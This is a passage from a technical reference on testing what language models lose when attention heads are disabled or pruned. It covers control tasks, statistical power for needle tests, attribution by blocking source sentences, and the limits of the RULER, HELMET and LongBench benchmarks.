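| Control: arithmetic | Sums of two numbers in a short prompt | No change; a fall points to wider damage | Sums that the intact model already gets wrong |

The two controls have the best support in the inference row, because Gema and colleagues used both to show that the heads they disabled mattered for retrieval but not for everything. Scores on the literal needle test in that row also fell in most of their models, so that test would understate the damage rather than miss it completely.

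The obvious example for the letter row is Llama 3.2 3B, whose MMLU score collapses after it loses a single head. The letter and full-text scores have to come from the same questions. Otherwise, if the score falls on a letter test about medicine but not on a full-text test about common sense, the cause could be either the answer format or the subject.

The examples row is the hardest to test cleanly, because a model that can't find the examples can't learn from them either. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) deliberately makes them hard to find by hiding a few relevant worked examples in a long, mostly irrelevant prompt. It tests the base version of Llama 3-8B, which depends on such examples, on problems from GSM8K and from MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. On the long MBPP version, a method that chose heads anew for each query could restrict over 95 per cent of them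 to nearby text with little loss. With a fixed choice of heads, performance dropped clearly once more than 80 per cent were restricted. A lower score on this test could mean that the model failed to find the examples or failed to use them, so the test should come with a second version that puts the examples right before the question.

The controls can fail because heads also help with some stored knowledge. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned GPT-2-XL and Pythia models using learned gates that mark heads as redundant for one benchmark. The models kept or improved their score on that benchmark but recited far fewer passages of their training data word for word. Recitation fell further as more heads were removed, whichever benchmark was used to choose them. People worried about privacy or copyright may welcome this change, but testing only the benchmark used to choose the heads would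 miss it.

Accuracy on the benchmark depended on which heads were removed. When the study removed the same number of heads at random instead, GPT-2-XL's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61 to 20 per cent. The score on the benchmark used to choose the heads therefore confirms that the selection worked, but is a poor guide to what else the model has lost.

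Perplexity is no more reliable as a general check. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 7.7 to 10.8 with the pruning method Wanda-sp and to 20.6 with their own method. Yet their method scored higher on MMLU, with 52.4 per cent against 34.4 per cent for Wanda-sp.

### How an average hides a collapse

Suppose a test suite has 20 equally weighted tests and disabling some heads lowers the score on one of them by 30 points. The average falls by 30/20, or 1.5 points. A gain of 2 points on each of 15 other tests would cancel this drop.

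An average can also suggest the wrong kind of damage, as it did for Llama in LongBench because of the two code tasks. Publishing every score addresses both problems, but testing 20 scores separately makes a false positive more likely. If disabling the heads had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" change at the usual 5 per cent level would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent.

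The researcher can use the table above to predict which test will be affected and treat the others as exploratory. Otherwise, each test needs more questions and a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for 20 tests.

### How many questions are enough

Take a needle test on which the intact model scores 95 per cent, and suppose disabling a head lowers the true rate to 90. If the two models get different questions, the number needed for each is about

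$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, the squared difference is 0.0025, and $n$ comes to about 430 questions per model. With the stricter threshold for 20 tests, it rises to about 820.

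Many long-text tests are smaller. *KVzap* (2026), a study of cache pruning, reports that most LongBench tasks have only about 200 items and low accuracy, which makes results noisy. With 200 questions per model, an experiment would detect the fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent a little less than half the time.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both. Only the questions on which the two models differ carry information about the change. Let $b$ be the share that only the intact model gets right, and $c$ the share that only the damaged model gets right. The bracket in the formula becomes

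$$b + c - (b-c)^2$$

With $b$ = 0.06 and $c$ = 0.01, the fall is still 5 points, but the bracket is 0.0675 and about 210 questions are enough. Both models answer every question, so the experiment takes about 420 runs instead of 860.

Pairing saves more when the two models make similar mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, $b$ would be 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 and $c$ would be 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so the bracket would again be 0.1375 and pairing would save nothing. In practice, a model with one disabled head will usually agree with its intact version on most questions. Graded measures such as log-probability save even more.

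### Deleting the sentence that holds the answer

All these tests infer a loss of token selection from wrong answers. A more direct test removes the tokens that the model should have selected and measures how much the answer depends on them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe how to do this for an ordinary model. They keep the model's answer $Y$ fixed, block every head from attending to a source $s$ (a sentence or a single token of the prompt $X$), and calculate the drop in log-probability:

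$$D = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s)$$

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, is given a report on an American football game in which Neil Rackers kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. When asked for his shortest, it answers 21. Blocking the sentence containing the 21 and the 25 should make that answer much less likely.

One can test a head by measuring $D$ in the intact model and again with the head disabled, using the intact model's answer both times. This takes four runs per question. The table uses invented log-probabilities, in nats, to show why all four are needed.

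| | With the sentence | Without the sentence | Drop D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −0.5 | −6.5 | 6.0 |
| Head A disabled | −5.5 | −6.5 | 1.0 |
| Head B disabled | −5.5 | −11.5 | 6.0 |

Disabling either head A or head B lowers the answer's log-probability by 5 nats, so they would score the same in an ordinary ablation. But disabling head A nearly removes the sentence's effect on the model's output, while disabling head B leaves that effect as strong as before, so the drop from disabling head B must have another cause. As with any other ablation, this test would still need many questions and matched control heads.

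A drop near zero can also mean that the model has stopped working and doesn't respond to any part of the prompt. Blocking the question tests for this, since a working model should still depend on it. Blocking an irrelevant sentence of the same length provides the opposite check, since it should change little in either model.

Changing the source text leaves it less odd than deleting part of it. If 21 is changed to 23 in the football report, the right answer becomes 23. If it is changed to 29 instead, the right answer becomes 25, which the model can find only by comparing all three distances. A model that can copy but can't compare might answer correctly only after the first change.

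The first token should stay in place. For a single head with its inputs held fixed, Go and Park give the exact change in the output when token $j$ disappears and the other weights grow to fill the gap:

$$\Delta o_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

where $o$ is the head's output before the output projection. In the three-token example from the start of this reference, where the head added 9.4 to the correct logit, deleting the selected token leaves only 0.4, nearly the same loss as zeroing the head. But suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on an attention sink whose value vector is almost zero. Deleting the sink multiplies the head's output by about 20, although the sink carried no content. A large effect would then say nothing about which words the model uses.

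Repeated facts cause the opposite error. If the prompt gives the distance twice, blocking one mention may change nothing because the model can still use the other.

### Predicting the effect from attention weights

Blocking sources one at a time gets expensive when nobody knows where the answer is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore train a shortcut called AT2. It gives each source the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

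where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ sends from the answer to the source, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient learned once for each head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, blocked a random half of the tokens 32 times in each, and fitted $\theta_h$ so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked the probability of the answer. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model.

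To judge the scores, they measured $D$ with the five highest-scoring sources blocked together, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of blocking random sets of sources. They used 400 examples from each of several datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, AT2 did about as well as a method that needs at least 32 blocking runs for every new answer. It consistently beat a plain average of all heads' attention, which did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one blocking run. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved answers on HotpotQA, so the scores pick out useful text.

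AT2 is less suited to comparing a model with and without a head. A head whose output is zeroed still computes attention weights, and AT2 with its old coefficients would still count them even though none of the head's output reaches the answer. The experimenter would have to relearn the coefficients for each damaged model. A large coefficient also does not prove that the model needs the head, because the head's attention may only predict which tokens other heads use. Running AT2 on the intact model could still help to find candidate sentences to block in the four-run test.

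### RULER, HELMET and LongBench v2

RULER has 13 synthetic tasks of four kinds: finding facts, following chains of variables, aggregating information such as word counts, and answering questions. Its standard texts run from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In Go and Park's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 93.9 on it at 16,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 99.5 even with 40% of its cache. Scores this close to 100 may hide a good deal of damage.

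The easiest RULER tasks may not require attention heads. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) gives results for texts of 1,000 tokens, including some for Mamba2, a state-space model, and a hybrid version that adds attention.

| Task at 1,000 tokens | Mamba2 | Hybrid Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| One needle, three versions | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 96.8 |
| One needle among similar ones, three versions | 47.2, 4.4, 4.2 | 87.0, 68.0, 37.6 |
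| Following variables | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 43.2 | 57.9 |

Models with and without attention score about the same on the single-needle tasks, at least at this length. These tasks also account for 23 of Mamba2's 43.2 points. The two models' scores differ clearly on the versions with many similar needles, so those versions are much better for testing heads. The variable-tracking task is a poor choice because both models score close to zero.

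HELMET leaves more room for scores to rise, since the untrained baselines in Ma and Okazaki's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, averaged only about 45 at 128,000 tokens. Its separate task scores, unlike the average, can distinguish several of the losses in the table of tests.

LongBench v2 questions have four options. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 per cent at 64,000 tokens, only 18 points above guessing. Disabling a head that matches answers to letters could remove those 18 points without affecting how the model reads long documents. Asking the same questions with just the relevant passage would reveal this, because the score would stay low on short texts too.

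The original LongBench can miss losses that a needle test finds. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) compressed models by storing their weights less precisely or setting some of them to zero. Most methods hardly changed LongBench scores, but both kinds of compression lowered needle-test scores. The models kept all their heads, so this is evidence about the tests rather than about attention. It is consistent with StreamingLLM scoring well on LongBench even though it restricts every head to the beginning and end of the text. LongBench scores can even rise when a model can use less of the context. Cache pruning improved accuracy on TREC, a LongBench task with many examples in the prompt, and *KVzap* suggests that the full prompt may contain too many examples.

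These baselines come from mostly older models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. For a newer or larger model, the score has to be measured before any heads are disabled. If it is near 100, longer texts or more similar needles can make the test harder until the intact model makes some mistakes.

### What a user would notice

Someone using a model with disabled heads sees only its answers. The table separates signs of damage that researchers have seen after disabling or pruning heads from those only predicted so far.

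| Sign | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent answer that leaves out details | Observed | Llama-3.1-8B dropped part of a company's name and address |
| A fluent answer with invented details | Observed | A long-text Llama-2-7B recommended the beach instead of the sandwich |
| A claim that the prompt lacks the necessary information | Observed | Qwen3-VL-8B, with the diagram in the prompt |
| A phrase repeated without end | Observed | Qwen3-VL-8B, mostly after heavy masking |
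| The right choice from a list, but no right answer to a direct question | Observed in pruned models | *The Benchmark Illusion* |
| A required output format ignored | Observed on short prompts | Llama-3.1-8B |
| An instruction from early in a long conversation ignored | Predicted | The model would have to find the instruction again |
| More answers taken from the wrong passage | Predicted | Intact models already make this error, but nobody has counted it before and after disabling heads |

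Both predictions are easy to test. To test whether the model draws on the wrong passage, the prompt could contain 20 similar customer records and ask for one customer's address. Scorers should record whether a wrong address belongs to another customer, is incomplete or appears nowhere in the text. To test whether the model loses an early instruction, the prompt could begin with a request to answer in French, followed by either 100 or 10,000 tokens of other text before the question. If the intact model answers in French in both versions but the damaged model does so only in the short one, distance from the instruction is the likely cause.

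None of these signs is enough by itself to show that a head is disabled, because intact models also invent details and overlook instructions. A user would need to give the same prompts to the model with and without the head disabled and compare many answers.
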